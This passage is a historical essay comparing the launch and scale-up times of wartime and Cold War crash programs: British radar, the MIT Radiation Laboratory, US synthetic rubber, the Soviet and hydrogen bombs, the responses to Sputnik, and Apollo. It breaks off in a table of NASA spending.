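The twenty stations eventually cost about £10 million, or £500,000 each, compared with £12,000 each in the grant of December 1935. Cortes and Lynch both take the £10 million figure from the same 1996 article by the historian Walter Kaiser, so their agreement does not confirm it. The two per-station sums may not cover the same things, but the gap is wide enough to show how little the government had committed when it first agreed to build. Nobody had to ask for £10 million in February 1935, and the low initial cost is part of the reason the early decision was quick.

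The chain reached full scale when fifteen of its twenty stations were working. Coastal radar went into continuous service in the spring of 1938 and all twenty stations were ready by September 1939, so the fifteenth must have started working between those dates. The later date gives a scale-up lag of at most 52 months. This figure covers only the original chain, and a wartime Fighter Command despatch in The Gazette describes a further "intensive expansion" of radar cover to the west after the Battle of Britain.

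In that battle, from July to October 1940, the Luftwaffe lost almost 2,000 aircraft and the Royal Air Force about 1,500. Germany gave up trying to win control of the air for an invasion. Collier is as certain as one can be about a hypothetical that Britain would have lost if it had delayed the stations to develop other kinds of radar first. Lynch thinks the Luftwaffe might have failed even without Chain Home, though it would probably have destroyed more fighters on the ground and dropped more bombs on cities.

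The argument for an early start holds whoever is right about the battle. If Britain had begun at the outbreak of war and taken the same 52 months, it would have finished in January 1944. Wartime urgency would surely have shortened the work, but the builders would have had to work five times as fast to be ready by July 1940.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The United States started its main radar program much later but launched it even faster. On 12 June 1940, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush brought Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it at that meeting, and the committee was formally created on 27 June, 17 months before Pearl Harbor. It began with eight members, no other staff and no precedent to follow (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). But its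 money came from the president's discretionary budget, so it did not have to wait for Congress, and it could sign contracts with universities and companies.

One of the committee's first sections studied microwaves, radio waves short enough for a radar antenna to fit on an aircraft. Existing equipment for those wavelengths was too primitive for military use. In September 1940 a British delegation known as the Tizard Mission arrived with plans and prototypes of British inventions to exchange for American ones. The British inventions included the cavity magnetron, a compact device that generates powerful microwaves.

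The NDRC responded by setting up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It chose MIT because some of the staff knew microwaves, others would be willing to move there, and the ocean and an airport were close enough for testing. About 20 scientists started work on 10 November 1940, about two months after the delegation arrived and several months before MIT had a final contract. The organizers called it the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose. By January the staff were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked them to make experimental sets for its planes. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

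The launch lag was two months counting from the magnetron, or five counting from the fall of France, which is still quick. The scale-up took years, as it had in Britain. The research agency spent about $28 million on radar up to April 1943 and eventually paid MIT about $100 million for the laboratory. Scientists at first expected to hand over a model for manufacturers to copy, but few companies had the facilities or experience, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Manufacturers had to send engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device, make drawings and test prototypes before they could set up production lines.

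### How OSRD started work before signing contracts

In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and the later stages of development. Congress now supplied the money. Bush ran the new agency, which kept the methods the NDRC had worked out in its first year.

Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, so the NDRC had no standard contract to copy. Gross and Sampat describe the method it used. A section of specialists drafted a proposal with a plan, a possible contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted at its weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests on the spot. The contractor then received a letter of intent and usually began work weeks or months before signing the final contract. Contracts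 ran for short periods, such as six months, with an understanding that the agency would renew them if the work went well. The contractor promised to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but was free to choose how to investigate it.

Committee members first recruited people they knew. In the summer of 1940 they also surveyed universities to find out who worked where, on what and with which equipment. They then picked the institutions that needed the fewest new staff and facilities. As a result, the money went to a small group, and MIT alone received 23 percent of all research spending. By October 1941, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists had taken part in the agency's research. To persuade employers to lend their best people, the agency paid for overhead on top of direct costs, at 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for companies (Gross and Sampat 2021, *The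 Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*).

Patents caused more trouble because the NDRC's first contracts gave it sole power to decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign, fearing that the government might license inventions built on years of their own work to their competitors. After long negotiations, the NDRC offered a new clause that gave the company the first right to patent and the government a free license for military use. It kept the original clause for places such as the Radiation Laboratory, where public money had paid for nearly everything.

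The NDRC signed more than 200 contracts in its first year. Its spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. Much of the evidence for how smoothly this went comes from people who worked there, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had policies to promote. But the dates of the Radiation Laboratory's opening and its contract support the claim that work began before the paperwork was finished.

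### One more contract

Every new program needs legal authority, money, capable people and terms that contractors will accept. The NDRC had largely secured these by the time the magnetron arrived, so it could treat the new laboratory as one more contract. The Air Ministry was in a similar position in 1935, with a director of research, a growing budget and a long relationship with Tizard, who already chaired its committee on aeronautical research.

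In American medical research, by comparison, experts were available for a year before their advice could lead directly to funded research. In 1940 the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, set up committees of medical experts to prepare for war. The committees knew which problems the military expected and hoped to commission research, but they never had a budget for it. In 1941 OSRD's medical branch got money and hired the same committees to review proposals.

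The NDRC had money and contracting power when it took over the uranium work in June 1940, but these were not enough, because its leaders still doubted the atomic bomb. They were already convinced about radar. A standing organization can shorten the time between believing in a project and funding it, but its leaders still have to be persuaded.

Gross and Sampat attribute part of OSRD's speed to its being new, which is a harder problem for the idea of a standing organization. OSRD had few rules to follow, an effectively unlimited budget and a director whom the president trusted. Older agencies accumulate procedures, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, was slow to redirect its grants in the COVID-19 pandemic. The NDRC was less than five months old when the Radiation Laboratory opened, so its record supports having the powers in place before the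 shock but does not show that an agency would still be quick after waiting ten years for a crisis. Gross and Sampat suggest either giving existing agencies emergency contracting rules or keeping a separate agency that the government can activate. In 2021 they knew of no American agency on standby for OSRD's coordinating role.

The wartime model also depended on its customer, the armed services, which helped choose the projects, tested the products and bought them. Gross and Sampat think the model fits climate change less well, because private companies would have to adopt much of the new technology and many governments would have to cooperate. Adoption was easier for radar, but the agency still had to send scientists to the front to show the military how to use it.

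Contracts also cannot replace missing knowledge. Scientists understood the basic physics of radar before the war, and the British gave the Americans a magnetron that already worked. The two-month launch depended on years of British effort. Research capacity is also more widely spread now, across thousands of companies rather than the hundreds OSRD could call on. A government that wanted to launch an AI program within weeks of a shock would need to have settled terms beforehand with the companies it relied on, which the NDRC found hard even with a war approaching.

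| Date on the clock (Britain) | Event | When | Months from then to full scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Defence committee reports the risk of German air attack | February 1934 | 67 |
| Trigger | News of Germany's plan to expand its air force | By July 1934 | 62 |
| (off the clock) | Daventry test | February 1935 | 55 |
| Funded program | Research station opens at Orfordness | By May 1935 | 52 |
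| (off the clock) | £60,000 for the first five stations | December 1935 | 45 |
| First result | One station working satisfactorily | Summer 1937 | About 26 |
| (off the clock) | Order for the rest of the chain | August 1937 | 25 |
| Full scale | At least fifteen of the twenty stations working | By September 1939 | 0 |

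## Synthetic rubber and the time it takes to build an industry

Within five months of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japanese forces had cut the United States off from almost all its natural rubber. The country had hardly any source of its own, and its army, trucks and 27 million private cars ran on rubber tires. The government created a synthetic rubber industry of 51 plants for about $700 million. The plants made very little in 1942 and less than half the planned amount in 1943, but by late 1944 they were making more than the tire factories could use. Britain had started its radar stations years before it needed them. American officials had almost three years' notice of the rubber problem, but on the day of the attack nobody had begun to build a plant for the most important ingredient of synthetic rubber.

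### Small plans before the war

In 1930 Army Major Dwight Eisenhower reported that a rubber shortage "would rapidly become acute" if an enemy cut the sea routes to Southeast Asia. He proposed subsidies for 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but the government did not act on the proposal. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, treats this as a missed chance, since guayule takes four years to mature and Congress did not fund a large planting until March 1942. On the common clock, Eisenhower's warning counts as general knowledge because no war with Japan was then in prospect.

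The warning came in January 1939, when Frank Howard, an executive of Standard Oil of New Jersey, visited the Army and Navy Munitions Board and then sent a chemist to describe three kinds of synthetic rubber. One was Buna S, which German companies already used in tires. Standard shared the patents with the German chemical firm I.G. Farben and took over the American rights when war broke out in Europe. In *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, Solo (1959) found no sign that officials had thought about making rubber in the United States before Howard's visit.

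After Germany defeated France in 1940, a committee of defense advisers recommended building plants to make 100,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. (Rubber statistics use long tons, of 2,240 pounds.) The committee reached that figure by asking interested companies how much capacity each would like to build and adding up the answers. The money had to come from Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC). The RFC's new subsidiary, the Rubber Reserve Company, was already buying natural rubber for a stockpile, and it now took over the plans for synthetic rubber.

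Jones thought the proposal reckless. In November 1940 he cut it to about 40,000 tons. In February 1941 he dropped it, after his deputy had calculated that the expected rubber supply would last three years. When the companies protested, he offered four trial plants of 2,500 tons each, with no provision for making their main ingredient. In May, after more German victories, William Knudsen, who directed defense production, told Jones to go ahead with 40,000 tons. The officials and companies who met to settle the details saw the project mainly as a way to compare products and processes. That September Jones's staff told Standard to stop designing one of the plants.

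Jones had some good reasons for doubt. The processes were unproven, and the companies pressing for the program stood to profit from it. Solo calls the delay tragic but concedes that in 1940 nobody could have proved that 100,000 tons was a wiser figure than 40,000. But Jones had no engineers of his own to tell him whether the companies were right, and he showed little interest in hiring any. He had the money and the power to sign contracts, as the sponsors of American radar had, but he was not convinced of the need.

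### Targets after Pearl Harbor

On 12 January 1942 the War Production Board, the new agency in charge of war industry, announced a target of 400,000 tons a year. It raised this to 600,000 in March and 800,000 in April. Jones later told a Senate committee that he had suggested most of the increases and that the board had approved them. He could say little about how he had chosen the numbers. Singapore had fallen in February, and the last shipments from Southeast Asia brought the stockpile to a peak of about 634,000 tons in April, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

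The launch lag was five weeks, from Pearl Harbor to the January announcement. It was so short partly because the RFC could borrow money without a new vote in Congress and the companies already had designs. The program of May 1941 is a borderline case, and counting it as a funded program would put the launch seven months before the trigger. The January date fits the rule better, because the 1941 program was largely a trial and had not led to any work on the plants that mattered most.

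### Oil or grain

Making Buna S takes three kinds of plant. The first makes butadiene, a gas. The second makes styrene, which chemical firms already sold. The third links the two into rubber, using about three parts of butadiene to one of styrene. Butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no existing supply to divert, and everyone expected producing it to be the hard part.

Chemists could make butadiene from petroleum or from alcohol. Standard favored making it from butylene, a refinery gas, although nobody had run that process on a large scale and refiners also needed butylene for aviation fuel. Russia had been making synthetic rubber from grain alcohol for ten years, and the United States had a huge grain surplus and spare capacity in its whiskey distilleries. But petroleum was the cheaper raw material in normal times, which mattered to companies that hoped to sell synthetic rubber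 after the war. In early 1942 officials planned to make nearly all the butadiene from petroleum and only 40,000 tons from alcohol.

They also believed that alcohol was scarce. In March a Senate committee under Guy Gillette of Iowa, a farm state, began to question this. In May the War Production Board discovered that the country could make 540 million gallons a year, almost twice what it had earlier estimated, and raised the planned output of butadiene from alcohol to 220,000 tons. Jones said of the earlier choice, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." Congress remained dissatisfied and voted in July to create an independent agency to make rubber from farm and forest products. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on 6 August and appointed a committee to investigate.

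The results supported the advocates of alcohol. In 1943 alcohol plants made about 130,000 of the country's 157,000 short tons of butadiene. Petroleum plants made so little partly because they competed with aviation fuel and partly because the process was difficult. Low priority was not the reason, since officials had given 184,000 tons of petroleum capacity the same top rating as the alcohol plants. Solo concludes that nearly all the petroleum capacity was wasted for the purposes of the war, because the alcohol plants eventually ran at up to twice their rated output.

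That judgment relies on hindsight. Nobody knew in 1942 that the alcohol plants would do so well, and backing both methods was a sensible precaution, as it was for making bomb material. But officials backed the alcohol method because senators from farm states forced them to, not as a precaution.

### The Baruch committee

Roosevelt chose the financier Bernard Baruch to chair the committee, and James Conant and Karl Compton, who both already had senior roles in wartime research, to serve with him. They reported on 10 September, five weeks after their appointment. In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) calculated that essential needs up to the end of 1943 would exceed the supply of natural rubber by 211,000 tons, even with no new tires for private cars. They thought an industry of the required size would normally take a dozen years to develop, but the country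 had to have it within two years of Pearl Harbor.

The committee judged every process in the program workable and opposed any further substitutions because each change would cause delay. It recommended that the government "bull the present program through" and add some capacity for safety. The plants would make 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 if construction stayed on schedule, but less than 200,000 if shortages of materials delayed it by four months.

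Its criticism of the administration was severe. The Rubber Reserve Company, the War Production Board and the Petroleum Coordinator, who oversaw the oil industry, had overlapping powers, and the committee could not establish who had made many of the decisions. One part-time adviser, helped by industry committees, provided the technical advice for an investment of over $600 million. The Soviet government had offered in February to share its experience, but nobody had accepted.

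The committee wanted one administrator with full authority. On 17 September Roosevelt created the Office of Rubber Director and appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, to lead it. Solo thinks this changed less than it seemed to, because the Rubber Reserve Company kept control of construction and finance. Jeffers's main job was to get equipment for the plants ahead of other war programs.

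He could save rubber much sooner than he could make it. On 26 September he imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour to reduce tire wear. Gasoline rationing followed in December for the same reason, although the country as a whole had plenty of gasoline. The tires already on cars and trucks held about a million tons of rubber, more than the new industry would make in its first two years.

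### One plant at Institute

Construction at Institute, West Virginia, began in 1942, and workers made the first rubber there on 31 March 1943, almost sixteen months after Pearl Harbor. The site's butadiene plant is almost certainly the first large alcohol-based plant in Field's timeline, where it starts up in February 1943. Field writes elsewhere that no butadiene plant was complete until April, but the date of Institute's first rubber supports the timeline. The butadiene plant was rated at 80,000 tons a year and had made about 151,000 tons by June 1944.

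Each part of a plant of this kind depended on the one before. Distillers had to supply alcohol before the butadiene plant could run, and the rubber plant needed both butadiene and styrene. Builders needed boilers, pumps, valves, heat exchangers and stainless steel, while shipyards, aviation-fuel refineries and later the atomic bomb plants competed for similar goods. One late component could hold up equipment that was otherwise ready. The alcohol process needed less of this equipment than the petroleum process, which is largely why the alcohol plants opened first.

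Attempts to save time with old equipment mostly failed. In February 1942 officials under the Petroleum Coordinator proposed converting idle refineries to make "quick butadiene". The Rubber Reserve Company neither accepted nor rejected the plan, and construction on a smaller version began almost a year later, when the refineries were busy again. Some builders used secondhand parts and left out spare pumps and bypass valves. The Rubber Director's office concluded in 1944 that this was a false economy, because the plants had to shut down while workers replaced broken pipes and installed the missing parts.

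### Why the building went as fast as it did

The builders' greatest advantage was that the chemistry already existed. German chemists had developed Buna S before the war, so American engineers had to adapt a known product and scale up its production. They did not face the kind of uncertainty that the atomic bomb's designers did.

The government paid for and owned the plants, while private companies built and ran them for their costs plus a fee. This was at-risk spending, since nobody had yet shown that the petroleum processes would work on a large scale. No company had to risk its own money on whether anyone would buy synthetic rubber once natural rubber became available again.

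Patents could have delayed the program, because several companies had claims on the processes. Officials considered making the companies pool their patents and leaving the payments to later arbitration, but settled for agreements that had much the same effect. In several fields the government paid a flat royalty and let the companies divide it, and technical committees passed information among them. Sharing was sometimes slow. Under an agreement of July 1942, only the Rubber Reserve Company could release the recipes for mixing Buna S to smaller tire makers, and it took about six weeks to do so. Solo adds that the agreements gave companies little reason to improve their methods, a drawback that mattered more after the war than during it.

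### First rubber and enough rubber

Output of Buna S was about 3,700 tons in 1942, 182,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 756,000 in 1945. The first year at full scale was 1944, when output passed three quarters of the 1945 figure, or 567,000 tons. Butadiene production figures narrow the date. Subtracting Solo's total for 1943 from Field's total up to June 1944 leaves at least 268,000 tons of butadiene for the first half of 1944, a yearly rate of more than nine tenths of the 1945 level. The program therefore reached full scale by June 1944, a scale-up lag of at most 29 months.

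In April 1941 Howard and other company men argued that substantial production would take 24 to 30 months, and that preliminary engineering would not shorten this much. Counted from January 1942, that meant the first half of 1944. The program took about as long as they had estimated, even with a rubber director, top priorities and a national emergency behind it.

The first synthetic rubber output came within about a year of Pearl Harbor, but sufficient output took much longer. Total production in 1942 equaled less than two days of rubber use at the 1941 rate.

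The date when output became sufficient depends on what it had to cover. The Baruch committee's minimum was 211,000 tons by the end of 1943, and production of all synthetic rubbers that year came to 217,000 tons. By that measure, the lag was just over two years. However, the minimum left nothing in reserve, and the committee had wanted almost 600,000 tons. Officials made up the difference by reducing military allocations, exports and planned stocks. It also helped that the Allies did not invade France in 1943.

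By the second half of 1944 synthetic rubber was piling up unused, but manufacturers were running short of natural rubber to mix with it. Rubber Reserve's experts had told the Baruch committee that natural rubber would need to make up no more than 10 percent of the total. By the end of the war the share was about 30 percent, and aircraft and heavy truck tires had to be made entirely of natural rubber. Mixtures also took longer to process, so for much of 1944 the capacity of the mixing mills limited production. The country was still short of some of the tires it most needed after the synthetic rubber plants had passed full scale.

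### What Jones's caution cost

Field argues that the country came close to disaster because Jones had obstructed both the stockpile and the synthetic plants, and that the shortage then hurt production and military strength until the end of the war. He thinks historians are wrong to describe the program as a near miracle, as they often have.

The output figures settle part of this dispute. The program badly missed its targets in 1943, the year planners considered critical, producing 181,470 tons of Buna S against the 400,000 that Rubber Reserve had promised. That is close to what the Baruch committee had predicted for a four-month delay. The figures also confirm that the program relied mainly on alcohol that year, but they cannot show what would have happened if Jones had said yes in 1940.

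An earlier start would probably have helped, but it would have saved less time than the length of the delay suggests. The plan that Jones canceled was about an eighth the size of the later program, and it relied on the petroleum processes that caused so much trouble in 1943 and 1944. Even so, another 100,000 tons in 1943 would have raised output by more than half, and engineers would have found some of the faults a year sooner.

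The case for a larger stockpile is better. Field estimates that natural rubber equal to the program's entire wartime output, 1.34 million tons, would have cost about $780 million to buy and store. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.16 billion. Jones argued after the war that higher bids would only have led growers to hold back their stocks. Field answers that growers had spare capacity and were anxious to sell before America built synthetic plants. His price of 20 cents a pound looks optimistic for a purchase equal to sixteen months of imports at the record 1941 rate, but the stockpile would have been cheaper even at triple that price. It would also have been available immediately, without the mixing problems of synthetic rubber.

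Field's largest claim is that the rubber shortage probably ruled out a successful invasion of France in 1943. American rubber use rose by 222,000 tons between 1943 and 1944, which he takes as roughly what an invasion required. Using up the entire stockpile of natural rubber at the end of 1943 would have left a gap of about 83,000 tons. The estimate assumes that the whole increase went to the invasion. A good part of it may have been civilian, since the Baruch committee had planned to give private cars 185,000 tons of Buna S in 1944, after none in 1943. Field also notes that landing craft were in short supply.

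Harm to production is plausible but hard to measure. Workers needed up to a third more time to process mixtures containing synthetic rubber, and rationing made it harder for people to get to their jobs. But Field attributes most of the wartime fall in manufacturing productivity to factories switching to unfamiliar products, and the tonnage figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of rubber problems. The official in charge of rubber claimed in November 1945 that no military operation had been delayed for lack of it. In 1944, though, the Army was stripping tires from vehicles at home to send to Europe and accepting some new vehicles without tires.

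| Date on the clock | Event | When | Months from then to full scale (at most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Standard Oil briefs the Munitions Board | January 1939 | 65 |
| (off the clock) | Jones accepts a 40,000-ton program | May 1941 | 37 |
| Trigger | Attack on Pearl Harbor | December 1941 | 30 |
| Funded program | Target of 400,000 tons announced | January 1942 | 29 |
| First result | First Buna S from the program | During 1942 | 18–29 |
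| (off the clock) | Roosevelt creates the Office of Rubber Director | September 1942 | 21 |
| (off the clock) | First rubber at Institute | March 1943 | 15 |
| Full scale | Output passes three quarters of its 1945 level | By June 1944 | 0 |

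## Reactions to a rival's success, from Hiroshima to Apollo

American officials in 1942 knew that synthetic rubber worked because German companies were already making tires from it. A rival's success can likewise show a government that something it has not yet built will work, and give it a political reason to hurry. Stalin reorganized the Soviet atomic project two weeks after Hiroshima. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and President Kennedy proposed a moon landing six weeks after a Soviet pilot orbited the Earth. The work then took four years for the Soviet bomb, almost three for the hydrogen bomb and more than eight for the moon landing.

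### Stalin's two weeks

Soviet leaders had known for almost four years before Hiroshima that a bomb might be possible. In the autumn of 1941 their agents in London obtained the conclusions of Britain's MAUD Committee, which also changed minds in Washington. Stalin's government ordered no work until a year later, when German troops were fighting in Stalingrad. The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) told the Academy of Sciences to resume research on uranium and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb or uranium fuel was possible. A small laboratory followed under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. On the common clock, an order for a feasibility report does not count as a start, though historians often date the Soviet bomb project from this decree.

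Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, were well informed about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of a history by David Holloway. A KGB officer later explained that Beria distrusted the reports. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he passed on what he learned as suggestions in seminars. He also lacked materials for a reactor. The New York Review of Books notes that one type needed heavy water, which the Soviet Union did not have, and the other needed more uranium than it could get.

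The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, on 20 August, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), which Stalin chaired, created a nine-man Special Committee under Beria to run all work on atomic energy, including "the development and production of an atomic bomb." The Special Committee had ten days to recommend which existing organizations it should take over. It had its own account at the State Bank and decided how much money, labor and material the project needed, and the state planners had to put those amounts in the budget. Boris Vannikov gave up his job as munitions minister to manage the factories and institutes. Outsiders could not ask what the committee was doing, and the Wilson Center describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited.

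Stalin launched the Soviet crash program two weeks after Hiroshima, a shorter lag than even the five weeks between Pearl Harbor and the American rubber program. The lag is four weeks if counted from 24 July, when Truman told him about a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference. Kurchatov's laboratory was already working, so Stalin was enlarging an existing project. In Holloway's account, he waited until Hiroshima had shown that the bomb could be built. Hiroshima also showed that the United States had the bomb and would use it, so the timing doesn't establish which discovery moved him more.

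### Four years with a stolen design

The Soviet Union is the obvious test of whether a rival's success can also shorten the engineering work, because Soviet designers knew much more than that a bomb would work. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945.

*Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) required a new design bureau to have a copy of that plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948, and a uranium bomb five months later. It allowed builders to start on the bureau's site without approved plans or cost estimates, and the state would pay their actual costs. The plutonium bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, twenty months late.

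The hard part was getting plutonium. Kurchatov's team had a small experimental reactor running on 25 December 1946, but the first production reactor, in the Urals, did not start until June 1948, after the original deadline for the bomb had passed. Uranium was also scarce. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust set up under General Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, which significantly hampered the Soviet project. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Kurchatov reportedly thought this had saved a year.

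The Soviet program took 48 months from Stalin's decree to its first test. The American program, with no design to copy, had taken 42 months from Roosevelt's "OK" to Trinity. This comparison understates what the spies contributed, because the Soviet Union was recovering from an invasion and the United States had the world's strongest economy. Most estimates put the time saved by espionage at one to two years. The Soviet designers' own bomb, which was lighter than the copy and almost twice as powerful, exploded in September 1951, about two years after the copy. That gap fits the upper end of the range, but the designers had given the copy priority, and their own bomb also drew on information from Fuchs.

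The stolen design therefore removed a lot of risk, but the designers would probably have spent some of the time it saved waiting for plutonium anyway. Gordin credits the project's speed more to Stalin's ability to force industry into the project, neglect civilian needs and seize equipment from Eastern Europe.

### A forecast of 1953

On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimate to October 1946, when the agency gave a range of 1950 to 1953. As the analysts studied the question further, they put more weight on the later date.

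The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little usable uranium. But in early 1947 a source at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a chemical plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium in that form was useful for making uranium metal, and the shipments could have supported production of up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts did this calculation but still concluded that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore.

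Steury also faults them for basing their timetable on the American project. They made no allowance for espionage, German scientists or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Groves made similar mistakes, and in 1945 he gave Congress estimates of up to 20 years for a Soviet bomb. Physicists such as Hans Bethe came closer, estimating about five years. Gordin points out that Groves was right about the obstacles but did not account for what Stalin would do to overcome them.

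### The hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, and the argument over how to respond soon centered on the hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had told the Secretary of War about the idea by September 1944, and a few people at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, had kept working on it.

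The Soviet test gave Washington a motive to build a hydrogen bomb but did not show that one was possible, because the Soviets had exploded an ordinary fission bomb. Washington therefore had more to debate than Moscow had after Hiroshima. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons program. Its members unanimously opposed a crash effort, although they thought a concerted one had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

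Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, disagreed. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he called it unwise to give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, had strong reservations. He served on the three-man advisory committee that Truman appointed, and by his account its meeting with the president on 31 January 1950 lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and told the AEC to go ahead.

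Truman's order on the hydrogen bomb was narrower than the public might have thought. He announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a private letter described in Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman* (2023), he asked the AEC to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work for later.

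March 1950 is a better start date for the funded program. That month Truman approved preparations for production, and Los Alamos began an accelerated program, with most of its staff working a six-day week. That makes the launch lag about six months. In May the AEC decided to build new reactors to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the designers expected to need. On 7 July Truman asked Congress for $260 million for new plants (Truman 1950), and he signed the appropriation on 27 September. The Korean War had begun in June, so the Soviet test was not the only reason for the funding.

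Meanwhile, nobody knew how to make the weapon work. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) left open whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. Early in 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked out how to use a fission bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel before igniting it. Their report appeared that March, a year into the accelerated program. The year was not necessarily wasted, since calculations showing that the older design would probably fail helped push them towards the new one. But more money could not have produced a working bomb until they had the idea.

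The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, with a force of about ten million tons of TNT. The experimental device was the size of a building and had its own refrigeration plant, and no bomber could have carried it. Even so, the test came 32 months after the accelerated program began, well within the five years the advisers had thought likely.

### Five American responses to Sputnik

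The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. American officials had ample warning, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites. President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not increase his worries about national security by "one iota". Congress and much of the public were far more alarmed, and the government's responses over the next year came at very different speeds.

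| Response | Date | Days after Sputnik | What already existed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First American satellite, Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 119 | A rocket that had flown in 1956 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 7 February 1958 | 126 | Military space and missile projects |
| NASA act | 29 July 1958 | 298 | An aeronautics agency, but no draft bill |
| National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 333 | Scholarship plans and earlier bills |
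| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 362 | The aeronautics agency's staff and laboratories |

Explorer 1 was quick because most of the engineering was finished. In September 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun had flown a rocket that needed little more than a live top stage to reach orbit, but the Pentagon had given the satellite job to the Navy's Vanguard project. On 8 November 1957 the Army got permission to try, and it succeeded 84 days later. Vanguard's first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December. The 119 days from Sputnik to Explorer 1 mainly show how quickly the Pentagon could reverse its decision and let von Braun use the rocket he already had.

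ARPA needed even less construction. Neil McElroy, the new Secretary of Defense, told Congress in November that he planned to create the agency, then did so by directive. It managed advanced projects, many of which the armed services had already begun, and used contractors and military laboratories instead of building its own labs.

The bill to create the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) had to be drafted from scratch, and Eisenhower did not send it to Congress until April 1958. NASA could still open two months after he signed the act because it absorbed an older agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had about 8,000 employees and three large laboratories.

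The education act had the longest history. Representative Carl Elliott and Senator Lister Hill of Alabama had wanted federal aid for students for years, and administration officials were working on a scholarship plan before Sputnik. Earlier bills for school aid had failed in disputes over race, religion and federal control. After Sputnik, supporters could present student loans and science teaching as national defense, and a Senate aide, Stewart McClure, later took credit for putting "defense" in the title. Because the shock helped them pass something they already wanted, the eleven months are a poor measure of how long it takes to design a policy from scratch.

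Eisenhower let NASA grow but did not start a crash program to put people on the Moon. In his last budget, in January 1961, he would not commit the country to human spaceflight beyond Project Mercury, the first attempt to put an American in orbit.

### Apollo's separate trigger

Kennedy was cautious too at first. In March 1961 he gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft. Then on 12 April Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The two embarrassments came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed to this request.

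Von Braun advised that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first. The Soviet Union was ahead because it had bigger rockets, but neither country had one nearly big enough for a landing. Both would have to develop one, which gave the Americans time to catch up. The long engineering lag was therefore a reason to choose the goal, though such a lag usually counts against a program.

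Kennedy proposed a Moon landing before the end of the decade on 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight. The United States had 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, but NASA could tell him roughly what a landing would require because it had already named the Apollo project, paid three companies to study a spacecraft, and started developing large rockets and engines. Congress voted the first money for the expanded program in August, which makes the launch lag four months. The danger had been visible since at least November 1957, when the Soviets put a dog into orbit.

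NASA's spending rose for five years after Kennedy's speech.

| Fiscal year (ending in June) | NASA spending (millions of dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| 1959 | 145 |
| 1960 | 401 |
| 1961 | 744 |
| 1962 | 1,257 |
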